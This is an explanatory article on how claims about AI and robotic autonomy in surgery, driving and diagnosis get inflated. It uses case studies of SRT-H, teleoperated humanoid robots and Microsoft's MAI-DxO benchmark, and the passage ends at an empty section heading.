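# Inflated claims about AI autonomy in surgery, diagnosis, driving and weapons: how they arise, what they do and how they are corrected

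## What an autonomy claim says and how to check it

An autonomy claim is a statement that a machine does a task without a person controlling or correcting it. Such claims appear regularly in news about medicine, transport and war, for example that a robot removed a gallbladder without human help, a program diagnosed illness better than doctors, a car drove itself across a city, or a drone picked its own target. Some are accurate, but others are inflated, meaning that they go beyond the evidence. The robot may have operated on an organ outside the body, or a driver in the car may have watched the road the whole way.

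People act on these claims. A driver who believes that a car drives itself may stop watching the road, and a hospital manager may buy a machine expecting to need fewer staff. Underestimating autonomy is harmful too, since a regulator who thinks autonomous machines are decades away will have no rules ready for those already in use.

The word "autonomous" is a poor guide to what a machine does. SAE International (2021), the engineering association that publishes the standard scale for driving automation, avoids it. Robotics researchers had long used the word for systems with the ability and authority to make their own decisions. Popular usage then broadened it to cover everything a machine does, so some speakers now mean a car that can drive anywhere and others mean any car with some automation. Lawmakers in some states use a meaning in between.

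### The five parts of a claim

A claim becomes checkable once a reader splits it into five parts: the task, the setting, the comparator, the human role and the outcome.

The task may be one step or a whole procedure. The setting may be a simulation, a file of old records, tissue removed from the body (ex vivo), a live animal, or routine use on patients and public roads. Task and setting vary independently of how much the machine does alone, so *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) scores surgical robots on three separate scales. The first measures independence from the surgeon. The second covers the surroundings, from a training board through silicone models and removed organs to a living, moving body. The third covers the difficulty of the task, from moving rings between pegs to stopping an acute bleed. A robot can score highest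 on independence and lowest on the other two. Most of the research surveyed in the paper was low on the scales for surroundings and difficulty. Groups worked mainly on simplified silicone models, and the ring-and-peg exercise was the training task they had automated most often. For independence, researchers were aiming at grade 2 on a scale from 0 to 5, where a surgeon must still supervise.

The comparator is whatever the system is compared with, usually people, and the conditions they worked under. Even comparisons between people can easily mislead. Nagy and Haidegger point out that a beginner may lose fewer patients than an expert because the beginner gets the low-risk operations. Measures of human skill also don't always apply to machines. A surgeon whose instruments travel a short, smooth path is probably skilled, but a robot can move smoothly and still sew badly.

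The human role includes more than operating the controls. In teleoperation, a person controls the machine from a distance. In supervised autonomy, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Remote assistance staff advise a driverless vehicle without steering it continuously. With driver assistance, the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. People also do work before and after the filmed part, such as positioning the tissue, picking the route or rescuing the machine when it gets stuck.

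The last part of the claim is the outcome the researchers measured. Success rate is the most common measure in surgical automation, according to Nagy and Haidegger, but it doesn't measure how the machine reached the result or whether a patient recovers.

An invented example shows how the parts of an autonomy claim can be exaggerated. A university team builds a robot to sew up cuts in bowel and publishes a careful paper about it. A newspaper reports the work under the headline "Robot surgeon beats doctors at bowel surgery without human help".

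| Part | What the invented team did | What a reader of the headline will believe |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The robot sewed one straight cut | The robot performed an operation from first incision to last stitch |
| Setting | Pig bowel on a laboratory bench | Patients in a hospital |
| Comparator | Four trainees using keyhole instruments | Surgeons in general |
| Human role | An engineer clamped the bowel in place; a surgeon watched and twice freed a snagged thread | Nobody took part |
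| Outcome | More evenly spaced stitches | Patients recovered better |

No single row is outrageous, since trainee surgeons are doctors and sewing bowel is part of bowel surgery. But each row needs its own evidence, and the invented team has none of it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a paper on what follows from test scores in machine learning, compares the steps from a score to a conclusion to the spans of a bridge, with a wider conclusion needing more spans. A writer can also inflate just one part of a claim. "Robot outsews surgeons on pig tissue" is accurate about the setting and the task but inflates the comparator.

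### Two scales for the human role

Engineers and doctors often summarize the human role as a level of autonomy from 0 to 5. The scale for driving comes from SAE International. For surgery, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, applied such a scale to the 49 surgical robots they could find in the clearance records of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by December 2023.

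| Level | Surgery, after Lee and colleagues | Driving, after SAE International |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The surgeon works without a robot. Example: a conventional open operation | The driver does all the driving. Example: a car whose only automation is emergency braking |
| 1 | The surgeon controls every movement of the robot. Example: the da Vinci system | The system either steers or controls speed. Example: adaptive cruise control |
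| 2 | The robot carries out a preset action that the surgeon has chosen and specified. Example: AquaBeam, a waterjet that cuts away prostate tissue | The system steers and controls speed; the driver supervises. Example: a motorway feature that keeps the lane and the distance to the car ahead |
| 3 | The robot proposes a plan for the individual patient, and executes it once the surgeon approves. Example: TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip surgery | The system does all the driving in set conditions; a person must take over on request. Example: a feature for motorway traffic jams |
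| 4 | The robot selects the best plan itself and, after approval, can finish without the surgeon stepping in. Example: none among the 49 | The system does all the driving in set conditions and brings the car to a safe stop by itself if something fails. Example: an airport shuttle on an enclosed track |
| 5 | The robot plans and performs the whole procedure, with no approval needed. Example: none among the 49 | The system can drive wherever a typical driver could. Example: a car that completes any road trip once it has a destination; no car had reached this by late 2025 |

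Of the 49 robots, 42 were at Level 1, four at Level 2 and three at Level 3. So when a hospital advertises "robotic surgery", it most likely means a machine the surgeon steers throughout.

An autonomy level is meaningless without the name of its scale, because authors draw the lines between levels in different places. *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery* uses a table that puts surgeon-steered robots at Level 0, together with traditional surgery. In *Surgery 4.0*, Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026) put robotic bone milling at Level 4, one level higher than Lee and colleagues do. They also put laser eye surgery at Level 4, although the surgeon sets the parameters and the lasers then cut and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. They describe the pacemaker as Level 5 "in all but name" because it senses, decides and acts for years with no clinician involved.

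The disagreement is about what to count. Gumbs and colleagues mainly consider whether the machine or the surgeon's hand alters the tissue. Lee and colleagues also consider who makes the plan, and on their wording a laser that runs a sequence the surgeon programmed would seem to belong at Level 2. Both readings are defensible, but a company that quotes the higher number without naming the scale can make its machine appear two levels more autonomous than it would on the other scale.

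The driving scale is limited in a different way, because its levels describe what should happen, and evidence of what does happen has to come from elsewhere. SAE International explains that the manufacturer assigns a car's level according to the division of labour the designers intended, and that nobody measures it. A prototype meant to be Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while a test driver sits in it, ready to intervene. A driver who has fallen asleep in a Level 3 car is still, under the scale, the person who must take over.

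The levels also do not rank machines by skill. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades because following a fixed track behind barriers is easy. *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* (DeMattia, November 2026) describes a system that can take a car from door to door through city streets, which is much harder. Mercedes still classes it as Level 2 because the driver has to supervise and keep both hands on the wheel. To address this, SAE International recommends stating the level together with the conditions in which the feature works, such as the roads, speeds and weather.

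### One autonomous step in a longer procedure

The claim "fully autonomous" can be true of one step in a procedure but false of the whole procedure. When a robot mills bone for a knee replacement, the surgeon first checks the plan and registers the patient's anatomy so that the robot can locate the bone. The robot then cuts the cavity for the implant while the surgeon watches. People still open the joint, fit the implant and close the wound. It would therefore be inaccurate to say that the robot replaced the knee by itself, although it did mill the bone by itself.

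*Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* makes a finer distinction between two designs of dental robot within Level 2. With a semi-active robot, the surgeon places the arm in the patient's mouth and the robot then drills. An active robot also moves to the site on its own. The two would look identical in a video that began when drilling started.

*Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the edition of the driving scale that SAE publishes with the International Organization for Standardization, separates features that cover a single manoeuvre, part of a trip or the whole trip. One of its examples is a car that drives off empty to find a space in a nearby car park while its owner shops. The car is driverless while it does this, but a human may have to do all the driving on the rest of the journey.

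### Capability, autonomy and readiness

Capability is how well a system does a task. Autonomy is how much of the task it does without a person. Readiness is whether there is enough evidence to justify using it in a particular place. Reports confuse the three, most often by suggesting that a system with a high test score is ready to work alone.

The clearest separation of capability from autonomy comes from work on AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes one imaginary agent at five levels of autonomy, each time responding to the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. Only the user's role changes between levels, while the agent's abilities stay the same. On this view, designers choose how much autonomy a system has, and a very capable system may have little.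 *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and tests, adopts the same distinction and notes that most evaluations of agents' autonomy still rely on capability tests.

The distinction also applies outside computing. A program that outscores specialists on written case histories has shown capability, but it has not shown autonomy if a person chose the cases, typed in the findings and decided what to do with the answers. A pacemaker, by contrast, acts alone for years but does only a very narrow job.

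Neither capability nor permission shows that a system is ready for use. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework for organisations that use AI agents, has managers grade what an agent can do separately from what they will allow it to do. The capability grade informs the permission grade but never settles it. Official clearance is weaker evidence of readiness than many patients would assume. Lee and colleagues found clinical testing data for only 19 of their 49 surgical robots. The FDA had cleared 44 of the 49 through a route that requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and laboratory tests can be enough to show this. Clinical data were more common for the more autonomous robots, with data for all three at Level 3 but only 13 of the 42 at Level 1.

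A benchmark result and a study of the software in use can each be sound and still not support a conclusion drawn from the two together. Reynolds (2026) discusses such a case from legal research in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. A hospital faces the same problem if it has read one paper on a program's test scores and another on doctors working with a different version of it.

### Tracing a claim to its source

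Once the five parts are clear, a reader can find out where a claim went wrong, or whether it did.

1. Find the earliest source. This may be a journal article, but also a regulator's file, a company's product page or a remark at a conference.
2. Write down its five parts, with "not stated" where the source is silent.
3. Do the same for the press release, the headline and the later repetitions, in order of date.
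4. Mark the first version in which any part changes.

The first change matters most because later writers tend to copy it. It may predate the news coverage, since research has found that much of the exaggeration is already in press releases. Reynolds proposes a similar but stricter procedure for AI tests, in which an auditor records the starting point, end point and supporting evidence for each step in an argument, then checks that each step starts where the previous one ended.

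*Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, reports, for example, that 6% of surgical robots have reached Level 3 and can perform tasks "such as suturing or tissue manipulation" under a surgeon's supervision. The percentage and the name of the scale match those of Lee and colleagues, but their three Level 3 robots mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles, and none of them sutures. The review's version of the claim therefore has a harder task, since Nagy and Haidegger place suturing fourth of five in difficulty. It also gives the human a slightly smaller role, because it omits the surgeon's approval of the plan. The setting is the same in both versions, and neither has a comparator. A reader who checked only the percentage would have found it correct and missed these changes, which may have arisen in this review or in a text between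 the two.

Sometimes a claim changes within one company. Lee and colleagues found three robots whose makers advertised artificial intelligence or machine learning on their websites, but the FDA's summaries for those robots mentioned neither. The researchers left open whether the makers had exaggerated or the summaries were incomplete.

The same check can show that a claim is too modest. Since 2015 the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", saying that every system it had cleared needed the surgeon's direct and continuous control. Lee and colleagues count seven of the 49 robots as more autonomous than that, including one that mills bone while the surgeon watches. People make a similar mistake about cars when they call a Level 4 prototype Level 2 because a test driver is on board, a practice that SAE International explicitly rejects.

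The truth of an autonomy claim can also change over time. The claim that driverless taxis were carrying the public around cities would have been false in 2015, but it became true within limited areas in 2020 through Waymo's service. The finding that no cleared surgical robot had reached Level 4 dates from December 2023, so anyone who repeats it should give the date or search the FDA's records again.

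## Robot surgery "without human help"

In July 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot had clipped and cut the two tubes that connect a pig's gallbladder to the rest of the body, with nobody steering it. News outlets soon announced that a machine had removed a gallbladder without human help. The study's central claim was true, but the inflated reports mostly exaggerated how much of the operation the robot had done and understated the human role. Some also misrepresented the setting and exaggerated how well the robot compared with surgeons.

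Surgeons in the United States remove about 700,000 gallbladders a year. In Science Friday's radio interview *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025), the Johns Hopkins roboticist Axel Krieger divided the operation into three large parts: freeing the gallbladder from the liver, clipping and cutting the artery and the bile duct, and taking the organ out. The robot did the second part, on organs from dead pigs.

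### How SRT-H works

Ji Woong Kim and colleagues described the system in *SRT-H* (2025), a paper in *Science Robotics*. SRT-H (Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer) is software named for the transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models. The arms and main camera belong to a da Vinci, a machine that surgeons ordinarily steer from a console.

The software has two parts, a planner that issues instructions in words and a controller that turns them into motion. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how they work. Every three seconds, the planner receives the five latest images from the endoscope, a camera on a tube. It produces the next task (for example, to place the second clip on the left tube), a yes-or-no flag for whether something needs correcting, and a correction, such as moving the right arm to the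 right. The controller receives the correction if the flag is on and the task if it is off. It combines this instruction with images from the endoscope and from two small cameras on the robot's wrists to generate roughly the next two seconds of movement.

Putting words between the two parts has a practical use, because a supervisor can correct the robot by speaking to it.

Both parts learned by imitation. People steered the robot through the steps while a computer recorded the images and the arms' positions, and the networks learned to reproduce what the people had done. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports about 17 hours of recordings on 34 pig tissues, cut into some 16,000 labelled sequences. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which released the team's recordings to other researchers, gives slightly higher figures of about 20 hours and 18,000 demonstrations, also for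 34 tissues.

In more than a quarter of those demonstrations, the operator began by deliberately putting an instrument in the wrong place, then showed how to recover. A robot trained only on perfect runs has no example to follow when it misses a grasp, and over a long series of steps it will eventually miss one.

### The test on eight gallbladders

The team then ran SRT-H on eight gallbladders that were not in the training data. It completed all 17 steps on each, and nobody took over the controls.

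Only nine of the 17 steps in Hansen and colleagues' breakdown are surgical actions: the robot grasps the gallbladder once, places three clips on each tube and makes one cut in each. In the other eight, the arm returns to its starting position, where it gets a new clip or a different tool.

People did a good deal of work around those steps. Hansen and colleagues report that before the training recordings, someone dissected the tissue by hand until both tubes were clearly visible. During the recordings, a stationary third robot arm held the gallbladder almost upright, a rack supported the tissue from below, and a clamp stopped bile from leaking out. An open frame stood in for the wall of the abdomen, so people could easily reach in to reload clips. The team also excluded about 10% of the tissues because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct. The paper describes this preparation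 only for the recordings, but somebody must have exposed the tubes on the eight test organs too, since none of the 17 steps does so.

People were also involved during the run. The robot paused automatically while they loaded clips or swapped the clip applier for the scissors, work that *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* compares to a surgical nurse's. Each organ needed six clips and two cuts, so these pauses were a regular part of the procedure.

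The phrase "without human intervention", which the researchers use in their abstract, is therefore fair if it means that nobody corrected the robot or took over from it, but "without human help" is wrong. Human surgeons don't load their own clips either, so the pauses for loading take little away from the result. An accurate short version is that the robot did the surgeon's part of the clipping and cutting by itself, on tissue that people had prepared.

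The comparison with a surgeon was much more limited than the main test. SRT-H was nearly 41% slower than one expert, although it moved its instruments less and more smoothly. The researchers had modified the robot's instruments to go through the motions of clipping and cutting without closing on the tissue, so that the surgeon could work on the same organs afterwards. The comparison could therefore measure time and movement, but not whose clips would have held. Nagy and Haidegger's point about measures of surgical skill also implies that smooth movement is weaker evidence of skill in a robot than in a person.

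The 41% figure also doesn't measure how fast the robot can go. Krieger told Science Friday that the team had run it "quite slow" so that they could step in if something went wrong, and that the comparison was a small one. The figure therefore doesn't show that robots are inherently slow, just as the smoothness result doesn't show that they are better.

### What eight successes can show

Eight out of eight is a success rate of 100%, but eight is a small number. Suppose the robot fails on a fraction *p* of all gallbladders like these. The chance that it gets through eight in a row is then (1 − *p*)⁸. To find the largest failure rate that still fits the result, statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

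(1 − *p*)⁸ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31

The test is therefore compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 31%, the one-sided 95% upper bound. This doesn't mean that the robot probably fails that often, and the true rate may be close to zero. But a robot that failed on one gallbladder in ten would have a 43% chance of a perfect score, so the test hardly distinguishes such a robot from a nearly perfect one.

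| Successes in a row, with no failures | Highest failure rate that still fits |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The robot completed 17 steps on each organ, for a total of 136 successful steps. The same calculation applied to steps gives an upper bound of about 2.2% on the failure rate per step. But an operation succeeds only if every step does. If each step fails independently 2.2% of the time, a sequence of 17 fails about 31% of the time, the same figure as before. The project page for *SRT-H* lists the growing chance of failure in longer procedures as one of the main difficulties in the field.

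The bound also applies only to organs like the eight in the test, prepared in the same way, and no calculation can extend it to living patients. In a separate demonstration, the team imitated blood with red dye, which had not been part of the robot's training, and the robot still performed well. The dye changed the camera images, but it didn't keep flowing as blood can. In a living body, the robot would also have to handle tissue that moves with each breath and instruments or organs that block the view.

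### How one portion became a full operation

The broader claim appears on the researchers' own project page, where the main video is captioned "Cholecystectomy (gallbladder removal procedure) performed on a pig gallbladder". Cholecystectomy is the medical name for the whole operation, but further down the page the researchers explain that they focused on the clipping and cutting portions. In their abstract, they describe "step-level autonomy" and experiments on tissue outside the body.

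Krieger's own descriptions also varied. On the radio he said that the robot had done one of three portions. ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans* quotes him telling the *Guardian*, "What we've done here is really a full procedure." The quotation is short and may have lost its context, but a journalist who wrote "full operation" after hearing it stayed close to his words.

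The university's press release used the phrases "lifelike patient" and "flawlessly". "Lifelike patient" exaggerates the setting, since the robot operated on an organ from a dead pig. "Flawlessly" is true of the end result but not of the process. SRT-H corrected itself about six times per gallbladder on average, ZME Science reported, and in one of the team's videos the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once before a correction redirects it to a single tube. "Flawlessly" also obscures what is arguably the study's most important result, that the robot can recover from such errors.

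Later reports changed other details. Electronics360, an engineering news site, wrote that the robot could "perform gallbladder surgery with 100% accuracy" and that its results were comparable to a veteran surgeon's. The 100% was a success rate over eight organs. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the planner was 97% accurate in choosing the next step but only 70% accurate in choosing the right correction. No instrument closed on the tissue in the comparison with the surgeon, so that comparison could not have shown that the surgical results were equal.

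Two research assistants with no clinical role made the robot's training videos after a surgical resident trained them, and one of them made about 94% of the recordings. Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig* described the videos as showing Johns Hopkins surgeons, and Krieger also spoke of watching "expert surgeons". heise online's *Surgical robot performs gallbladder surgery independently* correctly called the people in the videos researchers, but reported that they were removing gallbladders, when the recordings cover only the clipping and cutting.

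The same articles often contain the correction. Cosmos states that the robot did the clipping and cutting portion. ZME Science, under its headline about zero help, reports that a person had to reload the clips and change the instruments, and that the wrist cameras were too bulky to fit through the small openings used in keyhole surgery. It also places SRT-H at Level 4 and the da Vinci at Level 0, on a scale that starts one level lower than the one Lee and colleagues used. On any scale, the grade can apply only to the clipping and cutting, because people did everything else.

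### The humanoid robots in San Diego

A year later, on 8 July 2026, *Nature* published *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery*, which had nearly the opposite design. The animals were alive, and people steered the robots throughout. Liang, Thareja and colleagues (2026) asked whether a general-purpose robot with a head and two arms could hold ordinary keyhole instruments steadily enough to operate.

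The robot was a Unitree G1, a commercially available model about five feet tall that the team nicknamed Surgie. A surgeon sat at a console, wearing a headset that showed the endoscope's view in 3D, and moved a pair of hand controls. Software translated the surgeon's hand movements into movements of the robot's wrists. This is teleoperation, the same division of labour as with a da Vinci, and it would count as Level 1 on Lee and colleagues' scale. The surgeons removed two gallbladders this way. A human surgeon assisted the robot at the table in one operation, and two robots worked side by side in the other.

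In bench tests of how well the robot followed its operator, the tip of the instrument strayed about 1.3 mm from a straight line, close to the roughly 1 mm that the paper gives for surgical robots in clinical use. On a circle 80 mm across, the error exceeded 10 mm. The robot's hand lagged the surgeon's by about 156 milliseconds, slightly above the 150 milliseconds described as desirable in earlier studies. In an exercise moving rubber rings between pegs, 6 surgeons and 12 novices made about as many errors with the humanoid as with a research version of the da Vinci, and fewer with either robot than by hand.

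UC San Diego's own announcement, *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*, makes clear in its title that surgeons controlled the robots. It also reports that the team had to recalibrate the robots several times during surgery, and that the operations took much longer than with existing surgical robots. Shanglei Liu, one of the surgeons who operated the robot, judged the procedure just as precise as one with a conventional surgical robot, according to the announcement. That judgment is consistent with the results of the ring exercise but not with those of the circles.

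The *New York Sun* then covered the story under the headline *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough* (Curl, 2026). Directly under that headline, the newspaper reported that skilled human surgeons had controlled the robots' movements remotely. According to The Next Web's *Humanoid robots just removed organs from live animals for the first time*, the surgeons controlled every movement from a nearby console, and in one of the two operations a surgeon also assisted at the table. The headline was therefore wrong, though it could have been true if the surgeons had controlled the robots from another city.

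ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) made a subtler change. Its captions describe the robots as "guided by surgeons", which is weaker than "controlled by". Its text describes one operation as "led by a humanoid robot and assisted by a surgeon". The university had also called the human at the table an assistant, which was correct in surgical terms because the robot held the main instruments. But the surgeon at the console, whom ABC's sentence omits, led the operation.

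Operations of this kind are routine with other machines. Surgeons performed about 3.15 million procedures with da Vinci robots in 2025, according to a company figure cited in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026). A da Vinci is a set of arms on a stand, and few people would mistake it for the surgeon. People are probably more likely to make that mistake with a machine that has a head and a human outline.

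SRT-H worked on dead tissue without anyone steering it. The San Diego robots made no surgical decisions when they operated on living animals. Someone who remembers only the headlines from 2025 and 2026 could easily conflate the two and believe that a robot has removed organs from living animals by itself.

### Where surgical autonomy stands

Robots have nevertheless carried out parts of operations on living animals by themselves. In 2022 Krieger and colleagues published results from STAR, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, which sewed two ends of bowel together in a live pig through keyhole openings while people supervised. STAR relied on planning rules written by engineers, a special endoscope, and markers that people placed on the tissue so the robot could track it. SRT-H needs no markers and works with a standard surgical robot, and its makers can in principle teach it a new procedure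 by recording new demonstrations. However, it operated on removed organs rather than a living animal, a less realistic setting than STAR's. Krieger said in July 2025 that the team's next goal was to operate on live pigs.

Other groups have since used learned systems in living animals. *The surgeon's third hand* (2025), an announcement from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, reports that researchers automated several surgical tasks in a live animal. Yee and colleagues list the tasks as holding tissue aside, picking up gauze and placing clips.

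In a September 2026 paper, Yee and colleagues in Seoul went further and let their system cut living tissue with an electrically heated instrument. They attached sensors to a surgeon's hand-held instruments during operations on four live rabbits, and trained the system on 849 recordings of the surgeon's movements. They then had it try to remove the appendix from four other rabbits using two robot arms. It succeeded in three, moving the instruments from the first approach to the final cut without the surgeon touching them. All four rabbits survived the following week of observation.

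The paper describes the considerable human role unusually clearly. The surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control and could take it back at any moment. The surgeon also pressed a key to tell the system which phase it was in: approaching with the grasper, lifting the appendix, approaching with the cutter, or cutting. The researchers had built software to recognise the phase from the video, but in the live animals its output matched the surgeon's choice only 24.6% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among four options. The machine was in control for 34 seconds in the first rabbit, 17 in the second and 15 in the third. In the fourth, a safety limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot at the handover, before the trained system had moved anything, and the surgeon finished by hand.

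The researchers write in their introduction, "We do not claim full autonomy". The study used too few animals to show much beyond feasibility. By the same reasoning as for SRT-H, three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 75%.

Krieger's group has meanwhile turned to tumours. Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy*, tested a robot on eight gel models of kidneys, made from patients' scans. Cutting out a tumour is harder to check than placing a clip, because a surgeon who accidentally cuts into the tumour may not find out until the laboratory report arrives. The robot removed all eight tumours in 77 cuts without cutting into any of them. It aimed to leave a 6 mm border of surrounding tissue on each tumour, and the actual thickness differed from this by 1.6 mm on average. People supervised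 the work and checked each new cutting plan. The models imitated open surgery, with the kidney already exposed, and did not bleed.

| Study | Operated on | What the machine did by itself | What people did | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR, 2022 | Live pig | Sewed two ends of bowel together | Marked the tissue, supervised | Yes |
| SRT-H, 2025 | Removed pig gallbladders | Clipped and cut the duct and the artery | Exposed the tubes, loaded clips, swapped tools, supervised | 8 of 8 |
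| San Diego humanoids, 2026 | Live pigs | Followed the surgeon's hands | Steered every movement | 2 of 2 |
| Yee and colleagues, 2026 | Live rabbits | Grasped, lifted and cut off the appendix | Placed the instruments, chose each phase, supervised | 3 of 4 |
| Kilmer and colleagues, 2026 | Gel kidneys | Cut out the tumour | Checked each plan, supervised | 8 of 8 |

Hospitals are far behind these experiments. Lee and colleagues' count of surgical robots cleared in the United States, still the most detailed, found that surgeons steer most of the machines throughout. Later descriptions agree. Nordqvist (September 2026), in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, found that surgeons still control operations in hospitals. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, puts most commercial systems at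 Level 0, or "no autonomy".

No report up to December 2026 appears to describe a robot working through a long series of steps on a human patient's soft tissue and choosing each step from its camera images, as SRT-H did on its eight gallbladders. But machines have carried out planned steps on people for decades. Kilmer and colleagues date the beginning of autonomous surgery to 1991, with PROBOT, a robot for removing prostate tissue. The other familiar examples are laser eye surgery and bone milling for knee and hip implants.

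These procedures came first because the target is predictable. Bone keeps its shape while the robot cuts it, so a plan made from a scan stays valid. A kidney or a gallbladder bends when an instrument touches it and changes with every cut, so the robot has to keep recalculating where everything is. The claim that robots never operate on people by themselves therefore understates what they do in bone and eye surgery, though it is true of most of what patients would call an operation.

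Krieger expects autonomy to arrive in hospitals the way it arrived in cars, one function at a time. In July 2025 he said that the FDA had recently approved a camera that follows the operation by itself, and that suction and holding tissue might come within a few years. He thought a robot doing gallbladder procedures on patients would take much longer. When the interviewer asked whether such a robot would work independently of a surgeon, he answered, "Always surgeon supervision."

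## Microsoft's diagnostic system and the doctors it was compared with

The comparison group matters more here than in the reports about surgical robots, because the software was tested against doctors. In June 2025 Microsoft announced that its software had solved difficult medical cases at more than four times the rate of experienced doctors. In October 2026 the journal *Science* published a new version of the study, where the software scored 2.3 times as high as the doctors on published cases and 1.7 times as high on emergency-department records. The software's score was about the same throughout, but the doctors' working conditions and the cases had changed.

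The software is the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO. An orchestrator is a program that directs a language model through a long task by assigning its role and next step.

### A consultation with a case file

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe building both MAI-DxO and the benchmark they tested it on, the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench). They based the benchmark on 304 consecutive cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, published between 2017 and 2025. The journal picks such cases because they are hard and instructive.

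Each case starts with two or three sentences about a patient, such as a 52-year-old man in Argentina with a fever and failing lungs. The doctor or program can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case.

A second language model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case file. It releases a finding only in reply to a specific request, and it doesn't interpret results. In early trials, people and programs often asked for details that the published case didn't contain. The gatekeeper at first replied "Not Available", but test-takers could infer from this that the request was off track. The researchers therefore had it invent a plausible result consistent with the rest of the case, without marking it as invented. Doctors who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies flagged eight as potentially problematic and judged that none had given away the diagnosis.

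A sample transcript in the paper shows that the gatekeeper can invent much of a case. MAI-DxO's first hypothesis for a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling was an immune disorder, and it ordered a blood test. The gatekeeper made up a normal result. The program switched to Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder of certain white blood cells, and ordered a biopsy as the decisive test. The gatekeeper made up that result too, and it matched what the program had described as proof of the disease. Doctors taking the test use the same gatekeeper, so the inventions don't obviously favour either side. But the gatekeeper is a model with access to the correct diagnosis, so its biopsy reports are probably clearer than some that hospital laboratories produce.

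A third model, the judge, grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct, meaning that the core disease is right and the treatment would hardly change. The judge ran on o3, the OpenAI model that also powered the best version of MAI-DxO, so its grades might have been biased towards that version's answers. Microsoft's doctors checked 112 of the grades and disagreed with the pass-or-fail result in five, four of which they thought were too strict.

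### Five roles for one model

MAI-DxO uses a single language model to simulate a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses. The second chooses up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth looks for cheaper ways to get the same information, and the fifth checks the others for consistency. After a structured debate, the panel decides whether to ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis.

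One patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 focused on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. From the first round, the panel considered poisons available in a hospital. It asked about hand sanitizer and confirmed the answer with a blood test, for a total of $795.

The researchers charged $300 for each simulated visit and took test prices from a US health system's list. Averaged over all cases, the results were:

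| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a spending limit | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

All three versions of MAI-DxO in the table ran on o3. On its own, o3 scored almost four times as high as the doctors, so most of MAI-DxO's lead over them came from the underlying model. The panel mainly saved money. With no spending limit, it cut o3's cost by 40% and raised its accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. It helped weaker models more, and the average gain was 11 points.

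### The comparison behind "four times"

Of the 21 doctors, 17 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. Each worked alone in a text chat with the gatekeeper. The researchers asked them to finish as many cases as they could, and the doctors spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. The researchers barred them from using search engines, language models or other online medical sources, mainly because the journal's cases are online and a doctor could have found the answer by searching.

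MAI-DxO's 85.5% score covers all 304 cases, but the doctors saw only the 56 newest. On those 56, MAI-DxO without a spending limit got 47 right, or 83.9%. Using that score hardly changes the ratio between the program's accuracy and the doctors', which falls from 4.3 to 4.2. Chance doesn't explain the gap, because the 95% confidence interval for the program's score on the 56 cases runs from about 72% to 91%, and the best of the 21 doctors reached 41%.

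The program might also have reproduced published answers from its training data. The 56 newest cases help test this, because the journal published most of them after the developers finished collecting the models' training data. MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the older cases.

Microsoft promoted the system as both more accurate and cheaper than doctors, but the record score and the savings came from different versions. The version that scored 85.5% spent more than twice as much on tests as the doctors did. The version that cost less than the doctors scored 79.9%, still four times the doctors' rate.

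### How the limits fared in the news

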